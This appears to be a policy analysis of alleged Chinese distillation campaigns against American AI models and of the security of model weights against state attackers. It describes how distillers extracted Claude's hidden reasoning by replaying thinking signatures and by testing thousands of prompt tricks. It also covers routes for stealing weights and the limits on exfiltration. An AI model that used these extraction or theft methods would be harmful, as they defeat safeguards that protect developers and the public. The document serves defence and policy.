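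The disguise usually comes from proxy services known as "transfer stations", which resell access to American models. Anthropic writes in its September report that these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and often use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. Using a stolen key is unauthorised access to the customer's account, so some distillation depends on an intrusion. But the victim of that intrusion is the customer, and the thief is probably the proxy service or one of its suppliers.

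Some ways of extracting hidden reasoning also resemble hacking. When Claude answers through the API, it returns a reference called a thinking signature in place of its full reasoning, which the API uses to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened a new session and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Anthropic says another company, which it doesn't name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few that had worked.

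### The disclosures of February and the memo of April

In February 2026, three American companies described distillation of their models. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get round its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

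Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and Claude's response to it.

Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company with "high confidence" and gave some reasons, which it had not done for GTG-1002. It used data attached to the requests to trace them to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match them to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check the underlying data, but this is good evidence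 of who employed the users, which investigators rarely get from malware.

In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of using jailbreaks and tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. He predicted that models built this way might not keep up as companies became better at preventing such copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

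### Anthropic's figures for Alibaba and others

By September Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and called this the largest distillation campaign it had measured. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly three million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

The operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before its answer. Software then saved the reasoning and converted it into training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. The operators used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

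The table sets Anthropic's counts beside the agencies' list of companies.

| Company | Exchanges, Anthropic's February post | Exchanges, Anthropic's September report | Named by the agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million (May to July) | Yes |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Yes |
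| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not accused | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | Yes |
| StepFun | Not accused | Not accused | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | No |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | No |

The counts don't rank the companies reliably because they cover different periods and mix different activities. Z.AI used most of its exchanges to tidy up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the forwarding also gave its customers better answers.

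SenseTime got some of its data by buying transcripts from vendors who had recorded other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service behind a shell company, probably to harvest customers' conversations. Blocking a company from opening accounts would do little to stop it from buying transcripts.

Shared proxies also complicate attribution. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too, so Anthropic can't have relied on the account alone to decide who had sent a request. Anthropic doesn't explain how it divided the traffic, and each company's total is probably less certain than the finding that it took part.

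### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names companies and models, which the April memo did not. The agencies write that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, because a government can know what a company is doing without having ordered, funded or wanted it. The agencies don't call the distillation state-sponsored. They describe government awareness only as "likely", which American intelligence analysts use to mean a probability of 55 to 80%.

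The Chinese government must have known of at least the accusation by April, because its embassy in Washington replied to the White House memo. The practice was hardly secret. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, job advertisements, company disclosures and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. If the agencies meant only that Beijing knew of the practice in general, 55 to 80% seems rather low. To claim that officials knew of particular campaigns, the agencies would need evidence such as intercepted messages.

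SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese state directed or coordinated the distillation, and that they infer the state knew about it. The agencies publish the names of the models each company used, the abilities it wanted and the techniques for hiding the requests. But they don't explain how they traced requests to DeepSeek or Moonshot. They may have relied on the AI companies' records, secret intelligence or both, so a reader can't tell whether the advisory independently confirms Anthropic's findings.

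One of Anthropic's findings is slight evidence against close state supervision. A user whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army asked Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside army buildings. Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests from engineers building a case system for a Chinese police bureau. A security service running these schemes would probably have stopped such data from going to an American company.

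The Chinese military has an interest in the distilled models. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found military and public security applications of models built partly by distilling Western ones. This makes it more plausible that officials knew about the distillation, but the military could use a company's model without having told the company how to train it.

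### Models that came out too late

Some of the advisory's details about DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before that period ended.

At least eight of the twelve came out after R1. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, previews of two Gemini 2.5 models followed in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September, came out after the period had ended. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time for R1. The other two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product.

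DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, including several of V3 in the second half of the year. If the agencies meant all the later versions, most of the list becomes possible, but "mid-2025" would still be wrong. They may also have merged lists from several campaigns or mistyped a date. The agencies do not seem to have published a correction or explanation.

This also weakens the agencies' claim that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on the original V3, so the true cost couldn't have included data from a model released in 2025. Many people did misunderstand the figure, but DeepSeek disclosed its main limitation in the report, which is that it covers only the final training run and not earlier research and experiments.

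The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence allowing almost any use, so Moonshot could have downloaded it and trained on its outputs without deceiving anyone. The agencies also write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. Anthropic mentions Fable in only one of its distillation cases, apparently Z.AI's. Anthropic described only selected cases, so the two accounts are compatible, but neither confirms the other.

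These errors don't clear DeepSeek. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed people allegedly connected to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, early enough that the data could have been used to train R1. But the agencies should have caught the errors, and the rest of the model lists deserve some caution until the agencies explain what went wrong.

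### Denials and silence

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. Liu Chang, an embassy spokesman, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Neither reply, as reported, addressed the accounts or the requests.

The companies have mostly said nothing. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered Fox News when it reported on Anthropic's accusation in February, and none of the six replied to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because even an innocent company would have good reason to keep quiet when facing possible sanctions.

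A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington wants to keep access to the best AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Anthropic does have an interest of this kind, since it sells a product that competes with the accused companies' models, and it used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. But Anthropic's motives have little bearing on whether the requests came from Alibaba.

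### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large, sophisticated campaign doesn't prove that distillation is central, because a company can send millions of requests and get only a modest improvement from them. The agencies also write that distillation shortens development and lowers its cost significantly, but they don't estimate by how much.

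Lambert roughly estimated from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model that he worked on, used about 20 billion for the stage of training in which a model imitates example answers. He thought the data the two companies collected could improve a model meaningfully but was not crucial, and he considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

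That last judgement is out of date, because Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek in two weeks of July alone. On Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. That is far more than Olmo 3 used, so Alibaba probably threw most of it away, used it for something else, or sent much shorter requests than Lambert assumed.

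Quantity is a poor measure of how much a student model benefits from distillation. Lambert notes that answers from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. He also argues that reinforcement learning limits the benefit, because the student has to make its own attempts at each problem and its developer has to pay for the computing power. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay from a developer at the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, with the large gains coming later from reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check.

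Jacob Klein of Anthropic thinks reinforcement learning is what the distillers want, and some of the evidence supports him. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, Z.AI used it to write and test tasks, and Alibaba used it to help build the simulated environments in which its models practise. A student model still has to make its own attempts, but a strong teacher model can save the student's developer much of the other work. Klein told Fox News that the Chinese companies' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", though Anthropic couldn't quantify them precisely. Anthropic also says that distillation produced significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected, but it doesn't say how large those gains were.

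Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, testified to a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. He pointed to work in the companies' published papers that American researchers recognise as original. Cost is probably part of the appeal. The Zyphra essay suggests that Chinese companies could hire experts to write training data but prefer distillation because it is far cheaper. *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026) rejects the common belief that China has an advantage in data for frontier models. Xu visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, including the three accused in February.

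The best test would be what happens when distillation becomes harder, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a first hint. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. New US limits on computing power could push the release into 2027.

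This claim comes from one anonymous source, and Z.AI may prefer to blame American safeguards for an ordinary delay. In the same month, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model. If the source is right, distillation matters enough to delay a flagship model by at least some weeks. Its effect is then more than "negligible", but such a delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that these companies can't make progress without it.

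### Breach of contract or theft

Lambert calls "distillation attack" a horrible term. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he worries that it will discredit distillation in general, which academics and small companies rely on, though he accepts that some Chinese companies hack or jailbreak APIs and that stopping them matters. He has also pointed out that training a competing model on an API's outputs has violated the terms of service for years, and that the American companies took no action against the smaller developers who did it.

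His distinction seems right. Sending many questions and training on the answers is a breach of contract, and Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself. Opening accounts with stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the account holder does with the answers. A law against distillation would cover both, but existing law may already cover the fraud.

Calling distillation theft of trade secrets is harder. The Google files that Linwei Ding copied were confidential, whereas AI companies sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. Just Security considers it a novel question whether systematically collected outputs can count as trade secrets, and suggests that charges of unauthorised access might fit better because the distillers used false credentials. The models' hidden reasoning probably has the strongest claim to be a trade secret, since the companies take steps to conceal it.

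American companies also trained their models on text from the internet, often without the writers' permission, so many people find their complaint hypocritical. The two practices have something in common, but if writers lost income and AI companies lost their lead, neither harm would justify the other.

Just Security favours escalating sanctions because technical defences don't penalise distillers for trying. By mid-October, however, the United States had not put any company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Z.AI was already on that list for helping the Chinese military. A later Just Security article describes a bill that would require the government to publish a list of attackers and to report on the role distillation plays in each company's work. That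 report would be an attempt to find out how much distillation contributes, which Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues policymakers should do before they restrict models further.

### Finding coordinated accounts

An AI company can't recognise distillation from a single request. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for testing defences, notes that a distiller's query looks the same as a legitimate one. The Frontier Model Forum adds that every common method, including asking a model to explain its reasoning or grade an answer, also has harmless uses.

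Patterns across accounts reveal more than a single prompt. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is not evidence of distillation, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all seeking the same narrow ability, are hard to explain as anything else. The agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

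Proxy services make distillation harder to detect by mixing it with ordinary customers' requests. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Anthropic therefore tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It also makes some users prove their identity, which will inconvenience honest customers and may drive away people who have good reason to stay anonymous.

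Anthropic has also made the reasoning harder to extract. Claude now summarises it, and from Fable 5.1 new API accounts can't change the earlier parts of a conversation on which that reasoning depends. As a result, developers have less freedom to edit conversations, and honest users see less of how Claude reached an answer. Strong safeguards can work even against a determined company. Z.AI gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its employees thought had weaker protection. The safeguards therefore protected Fable but partly shifted the problem to other models.

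### Worse answers for suspected users

The agencies' most contentious recommendation is to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. A company might shorten the reasoning, replace it with different but correct reasoning, or vary the style. The company would not tell the user, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of such changes.

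Researchers have proposed several versions of this, which *DistillGuard* divides into corrupting the answers slightly, adding deliberate errors and giving less information. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes showing the original reasoning to authorised users and an edited version, less useful for training, to everyone else. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) also describes watermarks, hidden patterns in the text that might show up later in a student model's answers. Watermarks could help to prove where a model's training data came from, and they don't have to make anyone's answers wrong, but they don't prevent distillation.

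Altering answers can harm honest users, because the company has to guess who is distilling. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 5,000 that belong to distillers, and its detector catches 99% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.5% of the honest accounts. It would flag 4,950 distillers and 5,000 honest accounts, so about half the accounts getting worse answers would be honest. These numbers are invented, but any service with far more customers than distillers has this problem unless its detector is extremely accurate.

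As The Next Web points out, the honest users would have no way to know that their answers had been weakened. A hospital or an engineering firm could make a bad decision based on an answer the company had deliberately made worse. The distillers might cope better, since the agencies report that the distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Using a different but correct line of reasoning seems much easier to justify than adding errors. Banning an account is harsher, but an honest customer can at least appeal against a ban.

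### Sharing intelligence between rivals

Distillers spread their requests over several AI companies, cloud providers and resellers, and switch routes automatically when one blocks them. Each company therefore sees only part of a campaign. If OpenAI bans a proxy network, Anthropic would benefit from knowing which addresses and payment details the network used.

Anthropic says it already shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and Chan told Congress that the leading American companies were collaborating in this way. The agencies want more sharing, but SecureWorld notes that they don't specify who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

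The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work together on safety, is an obvious candidate for coordinating the exchange of evidence about accounts. In its brief on distillation, the Forum describes the common methods and calls for shared norms, but doesn't set out a system for this exchange. Its membership is also a limitation, since resellers and smaller cloud companies may see traffic that the large developers don't.

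Antitrust law is also a concern, because rivals who discuss their customers could also agree on prices or on whom to refuse. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Sharing a list of stolen credit cards or suspicious addresses seems close to what they had in mind. A joint decision to cut off a reseller would be riskier, since the reseller may be both a customer and a competitor, and a court might treat the decision as a boycott. Companies could reduce the risk by sharing only technical evidence and each deciding separately whom to ban. They would also need a way to correct mistakes, or one company's false alarm could get an innocent customer banned everywhere.

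Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate Judiciary Committee, favoured intelligence sharing and misuse monitoring because they also help against other threats. For example, an exchange of indicators that exposes a proxy network could also warn a company that criminals are using its customers' stolen keys. Toner warned that some measures against distillation could make American companies less competitive or divert resources from more important dangers.

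## Protecting model weights against a state attacker

An attacker who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities, whereas distillation can give a rival some of them. The attacker can also steal a model that the company has never released.

Most work on preventing such a theft builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and American national security officials. It classified the possible attackers, listed the ways they could steal the weights, and proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one class of attacker.

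### Five classes of attacker

RAND classifies operations rather than countries, since the same intelligence service may spend an afternoon on one target and several years on another. The lowest class, OC1 (for "operational capacity"), covers amateurs and indiscriminate attacks. OC2 covers professional hackers making a moderate effort. OC3 covers major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees, who may have little skill but already have access.

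OC4 covers the standard operations of leading intelligence services and state-sponsored groups, which can carry out more than a hundred of them a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

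On this scale, the known Chinese operations against technology companies look mostly like OC4. The BRICKSTORM intruders were patient and skilled, but they broke into many organisations, and nothing suggests that any single victim was a national priority. A Chinese attempt to steal the weights of a leading American model could well be OC5, so it may be harder to stop than the past cases suggest.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

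RAND lists 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. Some resemble cases in the public record. Storm-0558 used a stolen key to undermine a login system, and Murky Panda reached its victims through their suppliers. Others are specific to AI, such as a prompt that makes the machine running the model execute the attacker's code. The list also includes bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. Some routes that sound exotic are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer it is plugged into.

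The experts scored each attack route from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it against a technology company with only basic security. RAND then generally assigned the defence against a route to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use that route. Eight routes scored above 1 only for the two most capable classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might have no defence against those routes.

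These scores are informed guesses. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they agreed much less about what states can do. RAND thinks its list may well understate the threat. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What each level requires

The levels are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3.

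| Level | What it should stop | Main measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attacks (OC1) | Second factors at login, software updates, access logs, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
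| SL4 | Standard state operations (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations (OC5) | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

RAND recommends independent layers of defence because it assumes that a strong attacker will have an unexpected way in, such as a zero-day flaw. An intruder who gets through one layer should meet another that doesn't share the flaw.

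SL2 does not cover insiders such as Linwei Ding, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

The experts agreed less about the higher security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

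### Why SL5 was out of reach

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The main difficulty is that companies want to sell access to their models, which requires connecting the machines that hold the weights to the internet, at least indirectly. Weights on a disconnected computer in a guarded room are fairly safe, but customers can't use them. RAND thought that nobody could defend a connected system against a determined state with the products then on sale.

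Some of the missing defences have to come from a government. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, includes protected sites and counter-intelligence support among them. A company also can't hire a realistic opponent to test its defences, because commercial testers can imitate criminals and some state groups, but none can fully simulate an OC5 operation.

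Gekker and colleagues add that companies have too little reason to pay for SL5 themselves, because each extra layer of security costs much more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the public. They therefore suggest public funding, shared facilities or common rules, and name the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already guard nuclear secrets, as a natural place to start.

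They estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private investment. SL5 would take at least five years, so companies starting in July 2026 would reach it in 2031 at the earliest. But the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

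The gap may partly reflect different goals, since preparing an option is easier than running a company at SL5. Still, the earlier date looks optimistic, because the draft standard calls for security features that current AI chips lack and states that they take years to develop. Both groups also have a stake in the matter. The agenda discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from the recommendations.

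### A first draft of the standard

The draft, dated March 2026, covers the measures that companies would have to begin years in advance. It describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", groups of machines that hold the weights and run only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed. Researchers can experiment more freely in the rest of the network.

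The buildings would follow American rules for handling secret intelligence. They would generally have no windows or wireless devices. Shielding would stop computers' radio signals from escaping, and interlocking doors would stop anyone from following a colleague inside. Each enclave would occupy one building, and staff would have to carry weights to another building on encrypted drives.

The network has no parts that the public can reach, so it doesn't solve the problem of protecting a model that serves customers. It suits a model that a company uses internally, above all one that does AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect more of a leading model's value to come from such use. But if the company also sold access to the same model, it would need copies on machines connected to customers, and an attacker would do better to target those copies.

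The draft also leaves open how a company could train one model across several sites or spot malicious material hidden in training data. Governments and official bodies have produced less ambitious documents. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sets minimum security requirements for AI systems and is not designed to stop an OC5 operation.

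### Controlling copies and access

RAND recommends keeping the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because a company can't guard a copy it has forgotten about and a thief needs only one badly protected copy. Limiting the number of copies gets harder as the product gains customers, since every group of machines that serves them needs its own copy. Backups and versions saved during training also have to be protected.

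RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, while others thought such a tight limit was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests reducing the conflict with a restricted interface that would let researchers question the model or adjust its training but would have no command for copying the weights.

That helps against a bribed researcher or an intruder using the researcher's account, but much less against someone who controls the underlying system. Warp Panda copied its victims' domain controllers from outside, as entire virtual machines, so it never had to defeat the security software running on them.

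Requiring two people to approve sensitive operations stops a lone insider or an intruder who has stolen one account. It fails if the second person approves requests without reading them or if the intruder has both accounts. It also fails if an administrator can forge the approvals. One remedy in the draft SL5 standard is to split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone.

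The machines running the model can also refuse to run unapproved programs, as in the weight enclaves, which leaves an intruder with far fewer tools. But an approved program may contain a flaw, and the software that runs AI models is complicated and changes often. The attacker could also corrupt a program before anyone signs it, and the machines would then accept it.

### Encryption while the model runs

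Model weights are easy to encrypt in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing decrypts and uses the weights inside a protected part of the processor. Before receiving them, the chip sends a cryptographic proof of what code it is running. An intruder who controls the rest of the machine should see only encrypted data.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a promising next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024. Gekker and colleagues report that by 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were working to bring it to live services, as were Amazon and Anthropic.

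Hardware protection for model weights still has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues note that on Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia's AI chips, the protection depends partly on the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. And an attacker might extract the weights by combining operations that the chip correctly allows individually.

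A secure weight module would go further. Gekker and colleagues describe a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. It would have no operating system and accept only a few commands, such as a request to run the model on some text. It resembles the hardware security modules in which Microsoft now keeps its signing keys.

Unlike a signing key, which fits on almost any chip, a leading model needs many powerful ones, so each module would have to contain something close to a full AI processor. Several modules would have to exchange data securely to run a two-terabyte model. Firms in the field estimate that developing protection against state-level tampering would take 18 months to four years, and the complete device is probably several years away. The device would protect only finished models, because training constantly changes the weights.

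Even a perfect module has to give answers, and a distiller can learn from those. Gekker and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem.

### Vetting the staff

An ordinary employer checks criminal records and previous jobs. A government security clearance also covers debts, foreign contacts and travel, and lying on the forms can be a crime. The draft SL5 standard proposes five tiers of staff to approximate the clearance system. Only the top tier could enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people would always have to be present.

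Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough, because companies can't consult intelligence files. North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get American IT jobs, so some employers have failed even to confirm who they were hiring. Vetting before hiring also does little to detect employees whom a foreign service later approaches or threatens.

Gekker and colleagues cite Ding's conviction for stealing secrets for China's benefit as a reason for deeper checks. A judge threw out the espionage convictions a month after the agenda appeared. The case is also weak evidence for deeper checks at hiring, because Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his known discussions with a Chinese start-up began, so even a thorough check might have found nothing. Repeating the checks, which the agenda also recommends, would have had a better chance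 of finding something.

Vetting can also do harm. Many researchers at American AI companies were born in China, and a company that treated them all as suspects would lose good people, some of them to Chinese rivals.

### Limiting what can leave

Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so a limit on outgoing data hinders a thief more than it hinders a customer who only wants text.

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. An intruder could copy it out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about 4.4 hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days.

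An attacker can compress the model weights before transferring them out. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file to a quarter of its size, often with only a modest loss of quality.

| Outgoing limit | Full weights (2 terabytes) | Compressed weights (500 gigabytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 days | 50 days |
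| 1 gigabyte a day | 5.5 years | 500 days |

RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit, because an intruder who controlled the machines could switch off a software limit. A hardware limit works even if nobody notices the intruder, but it only delays the theft. The BRICKSTORM intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average, and the limit would have to be below 1.3 gigabytes a day to stop them from taking a full compressed copy in that time. Smaller models are harder to protect this way. At 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder could take a compressed model with 100 billion weights in five days.

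RAND reports that experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and easy to combine with normal business, while others thought it was ineffective and would cripple legitimate use.

Both sides could be right about different models. Suppose one group of machines holds one copy of the model and produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each. Its output would be about 3.5 gigabytes a day, well below a limit of 10 gigabytes. A company that used the model only for its own research might need little more than that.

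A popular public service might need 200 such groups. If each had its own 10-gigabyte limit, an intruder who controlled them all could send a different piece of the file from each and remove the full weights in a day or two. A limit on the total would help only slightly. Legitimate answers would already take up about 690 gigabytes a day, so the company might set the limit at 800. The unused 110 gigabytes a day would be enough to remove the compressed weights in under five days. The traffic figures are invented, but they show why Thiergart and colleagues make the limit conditional on the model being much larger than the output it has to send.

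The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. The draft standard creates some of this risk by having staff carry weights between buildings, though the drives would be encrypted.

### What the companies promise

AI companies set out their security aims in safety frameworks, most of which are voluntary. According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. These frameworks usually require stronger safeguards when a model becomes capable of something dangerous.

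Anthropic made the strongest commitment in its first policy, from 2023. The company promised to pause development if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its 2025 policy set a level called ASL-3, which required models to be "highly protected against non-state attackers", so a company could meet that requirement and still be unable to stop an intelligence service.

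Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February. The new version separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and presents those plans as a roadmap of goals instead of hard commitments. The company argued that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, keeps this structure. With this change, Anthropic is more honest about what one company can do, but it has also removed a deadline that might have forced it to try to meet the higher requirements.

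The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Eleven days later OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

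Google DeepMind came closest to saying explicitly that it aimed to stop state attackers. Its 2025 framework recommended RAND's security level SL4 for models that could automate AI research, though it presented this as advice for the industry as much as a commitment of its own. Gekker and colleagues add that the framework calls for confidential computing for the highest-risk models.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. In its own framework from the same year, xAI aimed to stop a motivated attacker who was not a state. So none of these five companies claimed in these frameworks that it could stop a top-priority state operation, and they seem to have been right not to, since RAND thought nobody could stop one.

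### How much protection is worth its cost

The main reason to start on SL5 now is how long it takes. A company can't quickly rebuild a data centre or get a chip maker to redesign a processor. If it waits until a model is clearly dangerous, it may have to run that model for years without the protection it needs. A theft also can't be undone. Wasil, Smith and colleagues argue in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that it could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond to an emergency involving the model, so the protection should be in place before the model becomes dangerous.

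Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort. Nevo, also the lead author of RAND's report, expects AI to make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. The case of the two students in Changsha who found a dozen possible zero-days in a month supports that view. If Nevo is right, a company that prepares only for today's criminals will fall behind even if China's priorities don't change.

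However, isolated buildings, special chips and duplicate defences are expensive, and they slow the company down. A researcher who is used to trying an idea at once would have to wait for others to review and sign the code. If only one company accepted these delays, it might lose its lead to a less careful rival, which would do little to improve security.

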